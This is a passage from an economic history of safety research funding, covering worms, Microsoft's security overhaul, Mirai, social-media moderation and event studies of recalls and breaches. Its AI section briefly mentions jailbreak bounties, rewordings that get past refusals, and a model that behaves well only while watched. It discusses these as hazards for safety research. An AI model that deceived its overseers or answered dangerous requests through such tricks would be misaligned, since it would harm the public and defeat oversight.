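| Goods | Makers and suppliers paid for | Others paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Better designs, fees for tests and some early experiments | Insurers: the first laboratory |
| Cars | Ford's crash tests, Volvo's belt, most airbag engineering and half of Cornell's budget from 1955 to 1957 | Armed forces: how crashes injure people and what forces a body can survive. An insurer: the start of Cornell's work on cars |
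| Lithium-ion batteries | Cells safe enough to sell and the search for faults after recalls | US government: methods for crushing, puncturing and overheating car batteries, and the investigation of the 787 |

Manufacturers mostly paid for research when it would give them something to sell, or when they had to explain a fault that was already costing them money. Outsiders did more of the research into how people got hurt, which gave no company an advantage over its rivals and could embarrass all of them. Insurers and the armed forces funded this research because they bore the cost of the injuries or fires, whichever company had made the product.

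The division was never complete. Ford began studying crash injuries in 1951, before it faced much pressure to do so, and GM spent heavily on airbags under a president who believed in them. The airbag also drew heavily on military research. Its crash sensor came from a fuse for explosives, and its propellant came from work on rocket motors.

The law had a large effect on how much research makers and suppliers did. Abeles counted 871 American airbag-related patents from before 1980 but only 270 from the 1980s, when carmakers spent years hoping to defeat the rule. There were 1,393 from 1990 to 1994 and more than 7,000 from 1995 to the early 2000s. Patents are a crude measure of research, and a growing market attracts them for many reasons. Still, TRW, a leading supplier, told regulators in 1998 that it had spent $332 million on airbag research and development over the previous decade, during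 which the law came to require airbags in every new car.

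## Case histories of software: personal computers, connected devices and social media

When Dell recalled 4.1 million laptop batteries, it had to replace each one. A software company that finds a fault can write one fix for every customer to download. Because fixing faults after release is cheap, software companies have less reason to look for them before a product goes on sale. Many came to rely on customers, outside researchers and attackers to find them afterwards.

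### Why software companies shipped first

Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that it was rational for software companies to put early release ahead of security. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, because they can exchange files and other companies write add-ons for it. The first copy costs a great deal to produce and later copies almost nothing. Customers who have learned one program also find it expensive to switch. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, and a company is more likely to become that firm if it releases early.

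Suppose the winner of a market will earn $1 billion, and a year spent on security would cut a company's chance of winning from 60% to 40%. The delay would cost the company $200 million in expected earnings. If repairing the flaws later would cost it $50 million, shipping now is more profitable, even if the flaws will cost its customers $500 million in the meantime.

Microsoft also needed other companies to write programs for Windows, and strict security makes programs harder to write. Windows NT, its system for businesses, could restrict what each program did, but most programs ran with an administrator's full powers, so the restrictions often had no effect.

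Anderson's best evidence that incentives matter comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Software companies were in the same position as the careless banks, since their licences generally disclaimed responsibility for any damage.

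### Code Red and Nimda

In June 2001, a security firm published details of a flaw in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's program for running websites, and Microsoft released a patch the same month. On 19 July, a new version of a worm called Code Red began to exploit the flaw. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours.

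Owners had little reason to notice the worm, because restarting the computer removed it and its main purpose was to flood the White House website with traffic from infected machines. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, a pattern real web servers would not show. Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. The parts of the internet with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

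The researchers then tested 10,000 of the infected addresses every day to see whether anyone had installed the patch. The share of patched machines grew slowly through late July, despite heavy news coverage. It doubled, from 32% to 64%, only after the worm started spreading again on 1 August. The patch was free and had been available for weeks, but many of the people who needed it did not know about it or had not installed it.

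In *Information Security*, Rhodes (2001) told Congress that Code Red had forced the Defense Department to briefly shut its public websites and had delayed FedEx deliveries. He cited a consultancy's estimate of more than $2.4 billion in costs, though such figures are rough because they include guesses about lost working time.

A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. According to CERT/CC (2001), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, it could infect computers through an email attachment or a visit to an infected website. The research firm Gartner then advised companies that had caught both worms to start looking for alternatives to IIS immediately. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001), the firm complained that patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly", which made the cheap program expensive to keep safe.

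Insurers did much less than they had done for electrical goods. eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* reports that, after surveying over 400 companies, one specialist underwriter had begun charging IIS users up to 15% more, but no other insurer planned to do the same. Microsoft called Gartner's advice against using IIS extreme and said customers who had installed its patches were unharmed.

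### What Microsoft changed

On 15 January 2002, four months after Nimda, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo on Trustworthy Computing, which is reproduced in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). When a new feature conflicted with security, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". His reasons were commercial. Microsoft was trying to persuade companies to do business over the internet using its new .NET software, and he thought they would refuse if they did not trust it.

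Microsoft then stopped work on new Windows features. In *Gates Memo*, a letter to customers a year later, Gates says that 8,500 engineers spent ten weeks on security training and searching the existing code for flaws, though Microsoft elsewhere put the number above 11,000. Steve Lipner, who helped run the effort, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that it was chaotic and that the security team was only one step ahead of the developers it was teaching.

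Gates put spending on Windows security in 2002 at more than $200 million, less than 1% of Microsoft's annual revenue of about $28 billion. If an engineer cost $120,000 a year, ten weeks of work by 8,500 engineers would have cost about $196 million, so the pause may account for most of the total. Gates's figure leaves out Microsoft's other products and the sales it lost by releasing Windows features later.

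Two lasting habits followed. In October 2003, according to Neowin's *Microsoft looks back at 20 years of its Patch Tuesday Windows update efforts*, Microsoft began releasing most patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which let companies plan for them. And in 2004, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* recounts, senior managers made a new process compulsory, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe its steps:

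1. A security adviser joins each product team at the planning stage.
2. The designers list what an attacker might want and how an attacker could reach it, which Microsoft calls threat modelling. They also switch off features that most users do not need.
3. Programmers follow safer coding rules and scan their code with automatic tools. They also feed the program malformed data to see whether it breaks, a technique called fuzzing.
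4. The team reviews the code again during public testing.
5. A separate security team examines the product two to six months before completion.
6. After release, engineers study each reported flaw and change the process so that similar flaws become less likely.

Products improved fairly quickly. Microsoft issued 40 serious security bulletins in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server and 9 in the first 320 days of Windows Server 2003, which went on sale 15 months after the memo. Lipner and Howard report only one bulletin in two years for the new version of IIS. Bulletin counts are a crude measure because they depend on how hard outsiders look for flaws and how Microsoft groups them. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early for firm conclusions.

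In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a Windows flaw that the ten-week search had missed. GAO, the investigative office of Congress, reported that the worm had affected federal agencies.

Some of this was safety research, because Microsoft developed new tools for finding flaws and published books about its methods. But it also drew on work that others had funded decades earlier. Fuzzing came from the University of Wisconsin in the late 1980s, and the US Air Force had paid for a study in the early 1970s that explained why nobody could secure a system by attacking it and patching the flaws this revealed.

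### Which customers pressed

The Air Force was also one of the customers that pressed Microsoft hardest. Its chief information officer, John Gilligan, controlled a $6 billion annual technology budget, and Microsoft was his biggest supplier. *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) reports that Gilligan had warned Microsoft's executives they could lose his business. Lipner replied that security was what customers "expect and demand".

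Gilligan could see the cost of bad software in the Air Force's accounts. According to SC Media's *How to cut patchwork… and save a cool $100m*, the Air Force was spending more on patching its systems than on buying the software. A family whose computer was slow because malware was using it to attack the White House website had no such figure to show Microsoft.

The Air Force stayed with its supplier and combined as many as 38 contracts into one agreement covering about 525,000 computers, according to Lopez's *New agreement will strengthen network security*. The machines would share a standard set-up, and the Air Force could send patches to all of them at once instead of waiting months for technicians to visit each one. Anderson's account of switching costs explains why such an angry customer stayed. Gilligan had influence mainly because he was a huge buyer who could negotiate.

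Customers could more credibly threaten to switch web servers, because Microsoft's IIS had a free and popular rival in Apache. This competition may help explain why Microsoft improved IIS so much.

Microsoft is the best case so far for the funding claim, because it was a profitable company that stopped work on Windows, its main product, to make it safer, and no law required it to. The case also supports Amodei's view that business customers value safety more than consumers do. Windows had been in homes for years, but the pressure to make it safer came mostly from large organisations. Home users still benefited, because they ran much of the same code. In August 2004, a free update to Windows XP turned on a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, for everyone who installed it.

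### Connected devices

In 2016, cheap internet cameras had no buyer comparable to the Air Force. That year, a program called Mirai scanned the internet for cameras, home routers and video recorders, and tried to log in to each with about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password, such as "admin" and "admin". Many owners had never changed the password, and on some devices they could not. The captured devices formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that searched for more devices and could be ordered to flood a target with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that it peaked at 600,000 infections.

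One early target was the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime. The company that had been protecting his site for free stopped because resisting the attack was too expensive, and Google took over. In October, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other services hard to reach for much of a day. Bursztein describes several of these attacks in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

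The hijacked cameras still worked, so their owners had little to complain about. The economist Hal Varian had explained this kind of problem in 2000, after similar attacks from hijacked computers. According to Anderson, Varian argued that a person might happily pay $100 to protect their computer from attack but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. *Information Security Economics* compares the owner of an insecure computer to someone burning coal, who gets the heat while everyone shares the smoke.

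Suppose Mirai's attacks did $60 million of damage, or $100 for each of the 600,000 devices, and that a unique password would have cost $1 per device. Spending that dollar would have saved society far more than it cost, but the buyer would have gained nothing from it. A manufacturer that spent it would have had to charge more for a camera that looked the same in the shop. A manufacturer that didn't could not easily have fixed the problem later, because such devices often have no way to receive patches remotely, according to Computerworld's *Mirai botnet explained*.

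The market did pay for one kind of safety work, protection against floods of traffic. Websites were losing money in these attacks, so they bought protection from companies that absorb the traffic. Better passwords would have been a cheaper remedy, but they depended on people who lost nothing in the attacks.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, whose security rules took effect on 29 April 2024, moved some of the burden to sellers. It bans easily guessed default passwords on most connected consumer products. Manufacturers must also tell people how to report flaws and how long they will supply security updates. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

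The law made the $1 password worth buying, because companies can no longer legally sell a camera without one in Britain. It sets no minimum period for updates and does not cover devices already in people's homes. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, will generally require at least five years of updates. Meanwhile, botnets have grown. In May 2025, one that used hijacked routers and cameras hit Krebs's website with about ten times as much traffic as Mirai had.

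### Social media

Most people pay nothing to use a social network. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so a platform's users and its customers are different people with different complaints. In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law also protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, and lets them remove posts without losing that protection.

They built large safety operations anyway. The auction site eBay was using the phrase "trust and safety" by 1999, mainly for measures against fraud, which would have driven away buyers and sellers. Social networks extended the work to spam, nudity, harassment, child abuse images and terrorist propaganda. In a typical system, users report a post or software flags it, and a reviewer decides whether it breaks a written rule.

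Some of the tools came from original research. In 2009, Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, which Microsoft gave away. It turns a known image of child abuse into a numerical fingerprint that still matches after the image is resized. Platforms can use it to recognise copies without a person having to look at them, but it can't detect an image that nobody has reported before. Almost every user, advertiser and government wanted these images gone, and few safety problems have such broad agreement.

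Spending on safety grew fastest after scandals. Facebook hired thousands of reviewers after Russia interfered in the 2016 American election and several murders were broadcast live. By 2021, the company said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security, many of them contractors, and had spent $13 billion on this work since 2016, roughly 4% of its revenue over those years.

Advertisers put the most pressure on platforms when their own ads appeared next to offensive content. In 2017, large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after newspapers found their ads on extremist videos. YouTube made it harder for small channels to earn money and promised to have 10,000 people reviewing content. A broader boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020 had less effect. More than 1,000 advertisers joined, but Facebook had millions of small advertisers, and its revenue from July to September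 was still 22% higher than a year earlier.

After buying Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk showed how far an owner could defy advertisers. He dismissed most of the staff. Australia's online safety regulator later found that the company, renamed X, had cut its trust-and-safety workforce by 30% and its safety engineers by 80%. In July 2023, Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Despite this penalty, he did not reverse the cuts. In 2024, X sued an advertisers' group that had set standards for acceptable content, and the group closed within days.

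Other platforms also reduced this work, though less drastically. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, included safety staff in the mass layoffs it began in November 2022. In January 2025, it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and narrowed its automatic filters to the most serious violations. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, conceded that Meta would catch less harmful material, but said it would also remove fewer innocent posts. Political pressure had also changed, and many American conservatives regarded content moderation as censorship. Companies had built these teams partly in response to public anger, and could shrink them when that anger turned towards moderation itself.

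Trust-and-safety teams mainly judged individual posts. They had much less power over product design, such as endless feeds or notifications that draw children back at night. Advertisers have less reason to object to lost sleep than to a harmful post beside their ads, and longer sessions bring in more revenue. Meta researched these effects. In a survey included in internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta had not published the finding and argued that reporters had exaggerated it.

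On 26 August 2026, Meta settled a case in which American states accused it of designing addictive products for children. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety settlement* (2026) describes payments of up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) gives the same maximum but fewer states. Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

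The maximum payment is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, and it came 14 years after the company agreed to buy Instagram. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, such a long delay makes a penalty much less effective. The case may also make companies wary of studying whether their products harm children, because such studies create documents that a court can read. Negligence law therefore needs some way to punish wilful ignorance, or it will discourage the studies most likely to reveal a hidden harm.

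### The habits that AI companies inherited

AI developers took many of their methods, and often their staff, from these industries. OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, had helped write Facebook's early content rules. They release a product, watch how people use it, correct faults and filter harmful material, as in chatbot moderation. They also pay outsiders to report flaws, a practice called a bug bounty that the browser company Netscape introduced in 1995.

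OpenAI's bounty programme, launched in April 2023, offered up to $20,000 for flaws in its software. It excluded tricks that made the model say forbidden things, because OpenAI did not consider them individual bugs that it could fix directly. An engineer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, so a model trained to refuse one dangerous request may still answer the same request worded differently. Developers have since offered bounties for such tricks, particularly ones that work on many questions about biological weapons.

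Anderson argues that searching for flaws one at a time favours the attacker. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 100 million hours will find nearly 100,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 10%. (Anderson gives the defender 10 million hours, which would make the chance 1%.) The defender does better by finding a change that removes a whole class of bugs, which usually takes research.

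Release and repair works well for some hazards and badly for others:

| Hazard | Does release and repair suit it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot insults its users | Yes | They complain at once, and each failure does little harm |
| A security flaw in a developer's own servers | Mostly | One patch protects every user, but an attacker may find the flaw first |
| A dangerous ability in a model that people have downloaded | No | The developer cannot patch or withdraw their copies |
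| A product that gradually encourages compulsive use | Poorly | No single event reveals the harm, and the fault may raise revenue |
| A model that behaves well only while people are watching | Poorly | Monitoring finds nothing to repair |
| A model that helps someone start an epidemic | No | The first failure could kill many people |

Speed matters as well as permanence. Code Red reached most of its victims within a day, while the patch took weeks to reach even half of them. An AI company can update a chatbot on its own servers much faster than Microsoft could update other people's computers, but that helps only if somebody notices the fault before the damage is done.

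Microsoft's engineers concluded that they had to do more before release. Lipner and Howard ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part of their process and wrote that penetration testing, in which experts attack a finished product, is "not the way to achieve security". If such a test found many flaws, they wanted the team to redo the earlier work. AI developers rely heavily on a similar test, red-teaming, in which people try to make a finished model misbehave. They have less choice than Microsoft had, because nobody can yet read a model's workings as a programmer reads code. Research that made this possible would let developers look for faults before an attacker or a customer found them.

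## Share prices and purchases: how much buyers and investors penalise danger

Code Red may have reduced Microsoft's future sales, but the company's accounts do not show how many customers chose another company's web server. Its share price is an indirect measure of any loss. Investors value a share by what they expect the company to earn, so the price falls at once if they expect bad news to bring lawsuits or drive customers away. An event study measures how far a company's share price moves, relative to the market, when such news appears.

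Suppose a company worth $10 billion announces a recall. In previous months, its shares typically rose or fell by 1.2% when the market rose or fell by 1%. On the day of the announcement the market rises 0.5%, so the expected return on the company's shares is 0.6%. Instead, they fall 1.4%. The difference of −2% is the abnormal return, equivalent to $200 million of market value.

A share can easily move 2% in a day for unrelated reasons, so one recall proves little and researchers average many events. Across 79 events, random movements of that size mostly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.2% in the average. An average fall of 0.4% is just large enough to detect, although nobody could pick it out in a single company's share price.

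### Recalls of drugs and cars

The best-known event study of dangerous products is Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). A conference version covers 32 drug recalls from 1974 to 1982, most of them large or hazardous, and 116 large car recalls by GM, Ford and Chrysler from 1967 to 1981.

Over the two weeks around the news of a drug recall, the manufacturer's shares fell by an average of 6.13% relative to the market. The direct cost, mainly the value of the recalled drugs, averaged only 0.53% of the company's value, so shareholders lost about twelve times that cost. The average fall was 3.76% when the Wall Street Journal did not report the recall and 6.36% when it did. In the five cases where the company withdrew the product indefinitely, the average fall was 12.18%.

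Jarrell and Peltzman could not attribute the gap to lawsuits. They suspected that investors expected customers to lose trust in the company's other products too. If only the recalled product had suffered, large companies with many products should have lost a smaller percentage of their value, but they did not. Johnson & Johnson's shares fell almost 16% in 1982 after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules, even though the company had not committed the crime.

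Carmakers' shares fell by an average of 1.6% over a similar period, which came to about $200 per recalled car. General Motors disclosed in 1983 that it had spent $33 million on recalls the year before, or about $35 per car. Oddly, Jarrell and Peltzman found no reliable link between the number of cars in a recall and the size of the loss. They blamed poor data, since the cost of a repair varied from about $10 to $1,000.

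Later studies cast doubt on the car result. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined it and, after correcting problems in the sample, found little evidence that car recalls had significantly hurt shareholders. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* studied 201 American recalls from 1980 to 2016 and found no statistically significant fall in the main periods tested.

The results for food recalls are closer to those for cars than to those for drugs. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* describes research in which meat companies' shares fell by an average of 0.63% within five days of a recall, and by 1.15% if the meat was a health hazard.

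In Jarrell and Peltzman's data, rivals lost about 1% of their value when a competitor recalled a product, even though they might have expected to gain. Gerard Butters, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who commented on the paper, found this nearly impossible to explain by lost sales. He calculated that if these losses were permanent, the 32 drug recalls would have cost an investor in the whole industry more than a quarter of the original investment. He thought investors had probably overreacted, but that a fraction of the apparent penalty would be enough to encourage strict quality control.

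Butters made two other points that limit what the study can show about markets. First, the government was already regulating drugs and cars, so investors may have feared stricter rules rather than customers' reactions. Second, the penalty was for recalls rather than for the defects themselves. A company that loses money only when somebody announces a fault has a reason to prevent faults, but also a reason not to look for them.

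### Expectations and harm

A fall in a company's share price reflects how much investors have lowered their expectations of its future profits. If they already expect bad news, the price will have fallen before it arrives. If a recall costs shareholders *K* and investors gave it a probability *p* beforehand, the announcement lowers the company's value by (1 − *p*)*K*. For example, if a recall costs $100 million and investors thought it 30% likely, the company's value falls by only $70 million on the announcement, because the price already included the other $30 million. A company notorious for accidents may therefore lose little value on the day of its next one.

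This correction makes little difference to the car result. Each carmaker had two or three major recalls a year, so the chance of one in any two weeks was about 10%. Allowing for that chance raises the estimated average loss only from 1.6% to 1.8%.

Investors can also be badly wrong. In 1974, A. H. Robins stopped selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device implicated in the deaths of some users. Two rounds of bad news cut the company's value by about $150 million. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that lawsuits would cost Robins the equivalent of $38 million in 1974, and cautiously suggested that the stock market's penalty had been greater than the harm to society.

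Robins filed for bankruptcy in August 1985, the year their article appeared. The company's chairman partly blamed the continuing burden of litigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dalkon Shield Company Files for Bankruptcy*. A judge later estimated the company's liability at $2.475 billion, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. The University of Virginia Library's *Dalkon Shield Claimants Trust papers* document payments of almost $3 billion to more than 218,000 claimants.

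At the 10% annual discount rate Jarrell and Peltzman used, the judge's figure was equivalent to about $650 million in 1974, more than four times the fall in market value. The whole company had been worth roughly $540 million before the news, so even investors who foresaw everything could not have imposed a penalty that large. Shareholders can lose only what they own, the same limit that weakened liability in Shavell's analysis.

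Investors may also overreact, by expecting a public outcry that never comes or by selling after a harmless embarrassment. But the share price may not move at all if the victims are strangers who cannot sue.

### Software flaws and data breaches

Microsoft and its competitors disclaimed most liability for their products, so software shows whether investors punish faults when the law mostly does not. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) studied 146 announcements of security flaws at 18 software companies over about five years. On the day of an announcement, the company's market value fell by an average of 0.63%, or about $860 million. These figures imply an average company worth about $137 billion, so the dollar estimate mostly reflects a few very large companies.

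Software companies' share prices fell more for severe flaws than for minor ones. They also fell about 0.8 percentage points more when the company had no patch ready. Investors gave vendors a good reason to fix flaws before the public heard about them, but not necessarily to write safer software in the first place.

Telang and Wattal express a vendor's loss from a flaw as the cost of making the patch plus λ times its users' losses, where λ is the share the vendor bears through lost sales, damaged reputation or liability. If a patch costs $2 million, users lose $500 million and λ is 0.1, the flaw costs the vendor $52 million. Competition raises λ because angry users can switch to another vendor. But the victims of the Code Red worm included the White House and others who had not chosen the flawed program, and a vendor bears none of these victims' losses unless a court or its customers penalise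 it for them.

Companies that lose control of personal data seem to suffer less. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, studied 79 breaches at listed companies between 2000 and early 2006. The causes included hackers, stolen laptops, lost backup tapes and careless staff. Shares fell by an average of 0.41% on the day of the news and 0.58% over two days. The estimated loss then shrank and was no longer statistically significant, and after ten days the shares were, if anything, slightly ahead of the market.

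Even the 0.41% figure may exaggerate the losses, because the largest companies lost little. If a company worth $100 million loses 4% and a company worth $10 billion loses nothing, the average fall is 2% and the average value is about $5 billion. Multiplying these averages gives a typical loss of about $100 million, although the actual losses were $4 million and zero. Acquisti and colleagues got more than $140 million per breach when they multiplied the average fall by the average value of the companies, but about $10 million when they calculated each company's loss separately.

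The study also allows a rare comparison between harm to customers and harm to other people, because some of the companies held data about people they had no direct relationship with. If customers do most of the punishing, breaches of strangers' data should cost a company less.

| Whose data the company exposed | Breaches | Average abnormal return on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 51 | −0.46% |
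| People with no direct relationship to the company | 17 | −0.60% |
| Employees | 10 | +0.19% |

Investors did not penalise companies less for exposing strangers' data. However, the groups are small, and whose data was exposed had no significant effect once Acquisti and colleagues allowed for other differences between the breaches. The number of people affected may matter more. In the nine breaches that affected over half a million people, shares fell by an average of 2.66%.

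Harming people who are not its customers can still be expensive for a company. The data broker ChoicePoint sold information about people who mostly bought nothing from it, and it let criminals obtain records on more than 163,000 of them. Its shares fell from $46.01 to $37.64 within a few weeks, and the Federal Trade Commission made it pay $15 million. Most of the people in its files could not penalise the company by buying less, so a regulator had to act for them. A year later, the shares had returned to their earlier price.

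The results of other event studies differ on which security failures cost companies the most. *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* describes one study in which only the theft of confidential data significantly affected share prices, and another in which companies lost the most when an attack made their systems unavailable.

Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, studied what cyber incidents cost companies rather than how share prices reacted. Romanosky (2016) used a commercial database of more than 12,000 incidents, fewer than 1,000 of which had usable cost records. A typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, which was about 0.4% of its annual revenue and about the same as its yearly budget for computer security.

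A survey by the Ponemon Institute had put the cost of a data breach at $3.5 million. Much of the difference between this figure and the typical cost is probably due to a few enormous breaches, which pull the average up. In Romanosky's own data, the average was almost $6 million, but most companies will have an incident nearer the typical one. In an interview with Insurance Journal (2016), Romanosky said a breach may be bad for its victims but "doesn't change the behavior or strategy of a company".

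Schneier (2016), a security writer, drew a different lesson from the same figures in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*. He pointed out that they leave out what the attacks cost everyone other than the companies attacked, so a low cost to the company does not show that it is spending enough on security.

### What buyers pay when they can choose

Share prices combine the reactions of customers, courts and regulators, while purchasing experiments isolate those of customers. In experiments presented at the same conference as the recall study, Lynch, Miller and colleagues had volunteers trade imaginary goods in laboratory markets and keep their profits in cash. Sellers could deliver a cheap "Regular" or a costlier "Super" that was worth much more to the buyer. Buyers learned which they had bought only after paying.

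When buyers could not tell sellers apart, sellers delivered Regulars, as Akerlof's theory predicts. Identifying sellers helped in some markets but not in others. To build a reputation, a seller had to supply Supers at the price of Regulars until buyers noticed, and some buyers never offered more. One seller's cheating could also make buyers suspicious of the rest, which might help explain why drug companies lost value when a rival had a recall. Enforced warranties worked much better, and markets recovered almost immediately without sellers having to build trust.

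Real products are harder to study because few carry reliable information about safety, so researchers have tested labels for connected devices. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson and colleagues (2020) asked people in Britain to choose between imaginary devices that differed in price, features and security label. Most labels made people more likely to choose a device, and for two of the label designs, participants were willing to pay as much for security as for better features. In *What is security worth to consumers?*, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people directly whether they would pay more for safer devices, and many said they would.

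Buyers who only state their choices don't have to spend any money. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini et al., 2023) gave 180 online participants a financial reason to answer honestly, and they still offered significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. They paid the largest premium for a device whose maker removed their identity from data it stored online, and the smallest for one that required a second step at login, mainly because they found that step a nuisance.

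Experiments with real purchases have produced conflicting results on whether shoppers will pay more for privacy. Tsai and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, showed shoppers a simple privacy rating beside each online shop, and those shoppers paid about 60 cents more on a $15 purchase to use a better-rated shop. Beresford and colleagues (2012), in *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy*, let students buy a DVD from either of two shops, one of which asked for more sensitive information. Almost everyone chose that shop when it was one euro cheaper, and even when the prices were equal, students did not clearly favour the other one. The visible rating may explain the difference, since shoppers in the second experiment had to notice the intrusive questions for themselves.

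Both kinds of study mostly concern protection for the buyer. A unique password on a camera protects its owner from spies and also protects other people from botnets like Mirai, so an experiment that combines both benefits in one label can't show which one the buyer is paying for. Studies of privacy labels also don't measure how much a customer would pay for a chatbot that refuses to help swindlers.

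### Why AI is hard to measure this way

OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when chatbots spread to hundreds of millions of people, so there is no daily record of how investors reacted to their early failures. Google, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, but they are so large that ordinary share price movements would hide the effect of most incidents. If a chatbot scandal cost a $2 trillion company $1 billion, its shares would fall by 0.05%. Share prices ordinarily move by about 1.5% a day, so a researcher would need some 900 similar scandals just to make the uncertainty in the average as small as the effect.

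Large share price movements are not necessarily easier to interpret than small ones. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which its new chatbot, Bard, made a mistake about a space telescope. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% in a day, a loss of about $100 billion, although the mistake had injured nobody. Microsoft had shown off its own AI search engine the day before. Investors were probably more worried that Google was falling behind than that Bard was unsafe, in which case the sensible response was for Google to move faster.

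Many people use chatbots for free, and rival subscriptions often cost about the same, so a preference for safety would show up in which product people choose rather than in what they pay. But they may also choose for speed, price, habit or the quality of the answers. An experiment can separate these motives by changing one feature at a time, as the label studies did, provided buyers can understand the feature. A label can include a promise not to store conversations, but it can't reliably state whether a model would deceive its developers, at least until someone has a trustworthy test for it.

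### Are the penalties large enough?

The event studies use different periods and methods, so their results permit only a rough comparison.

| News | Sample | Average fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Drug recall | 32 recalls, 1974–82 | 6.13% over two weeks |
| Car recall | 116 recalls, 1967–81 | 1.6% over about two weeks, but disputed |
| Car recall | 201 recalls, 1980–2016 | Not significant |
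| Software flaw | 146 announcements over about five years | 0.63% in a day |
| Data breach | 79 breaches, 2000–06 | 0.41% in a day, soon no longer significant |

The largest penalties followed products that could kill their users. That fits the theory that markets punish visible harm to buyers most, but drug makers also face stricter regulators and bigger lawsuits than companies that lose backup tapes. Comparing data breaches with each other removes some of these differences, and in that comparison investors showed no sign of caring more about customers than about strangers. The evidence that markets penalise harm to buyers more heavily is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

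Gordon and Loeb's limit of 37% of the expected loss gives a rough estimate of how much spending on prevention these penalties could justify. Suppose a drug company worth $5 billion expects one serious recall every ten years. A 6.13% fall in its share price would cost shareholders about $307 million, or $31 million a year on average, so the company could justify spending up to about $11 million a year on prevention. That would pay for careful inspection and perhaps some research.

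The large software companies had much more to lose. Telang and Wattal's sample averages about 1.6 announcements per company each year. At $860 million each, that is almost $1.4 billion a year, enough to justify spending up to about $500 million. By this standard, the $200 million Microsoft spent on Windows security in 2002 looks reasonable. An ordinary company with a 10% yearly chance of Romanosky's typical incident has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. That justifies at most about $7,400 in extra spending, which might buy better software but will not fund research.

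*Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) compares the market's penalty for danger with the penalty society would need. In its model, buyers cannot see how carefully a company works, so they treat a recall as a sign that it was careless. The price they will pay drops after a recall and then slowly recovers until the next one. Jovanovic estimates that reputation made up 8.3% of the value of American makers of cars and other transport equipment between 1978 and 2007.

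That was not enough to make companies as careful as they should have been. Jovanovic estimates that buyers got only 26% of the benefit possible in an ideal market, even though companies in the model fully compensate customers for every defect. The remedy would be a tax on each recall equal to about 60% of the average company's value, with a subsidy to keep companies in business. The exact figures deserve little confidence because Jovanovic relies on Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate for drugs, rather than cars, that shareholders lose twelve times the direct cost of a recall.

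Rivals' losses in the recall study might give competitors a reason to share the cost of research that prevents recalls. Butters estimated that for every $1 a drug recall cost directly, the manufacturer's shareholders lost about $12 and other drug companies' shareholders lost $25 to $50 in total. Such research might therefore be worth several times as much to the industry as to the company that paid for it. Jarrell and Peltzman thought companies might therefore have more room to cooperate on design and inspection than economists had realised. Fire insurers had already cooperated in this way through Underwriters Laboratories.

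## Publication counts: what AI companies choose to research

A company that fears a scandal can study the hazard, inspect its products more carefully or hire better lawyers. Its publications are a partial record of the hazards it has studied, whereas share prices don't show which of the three responses it chose.

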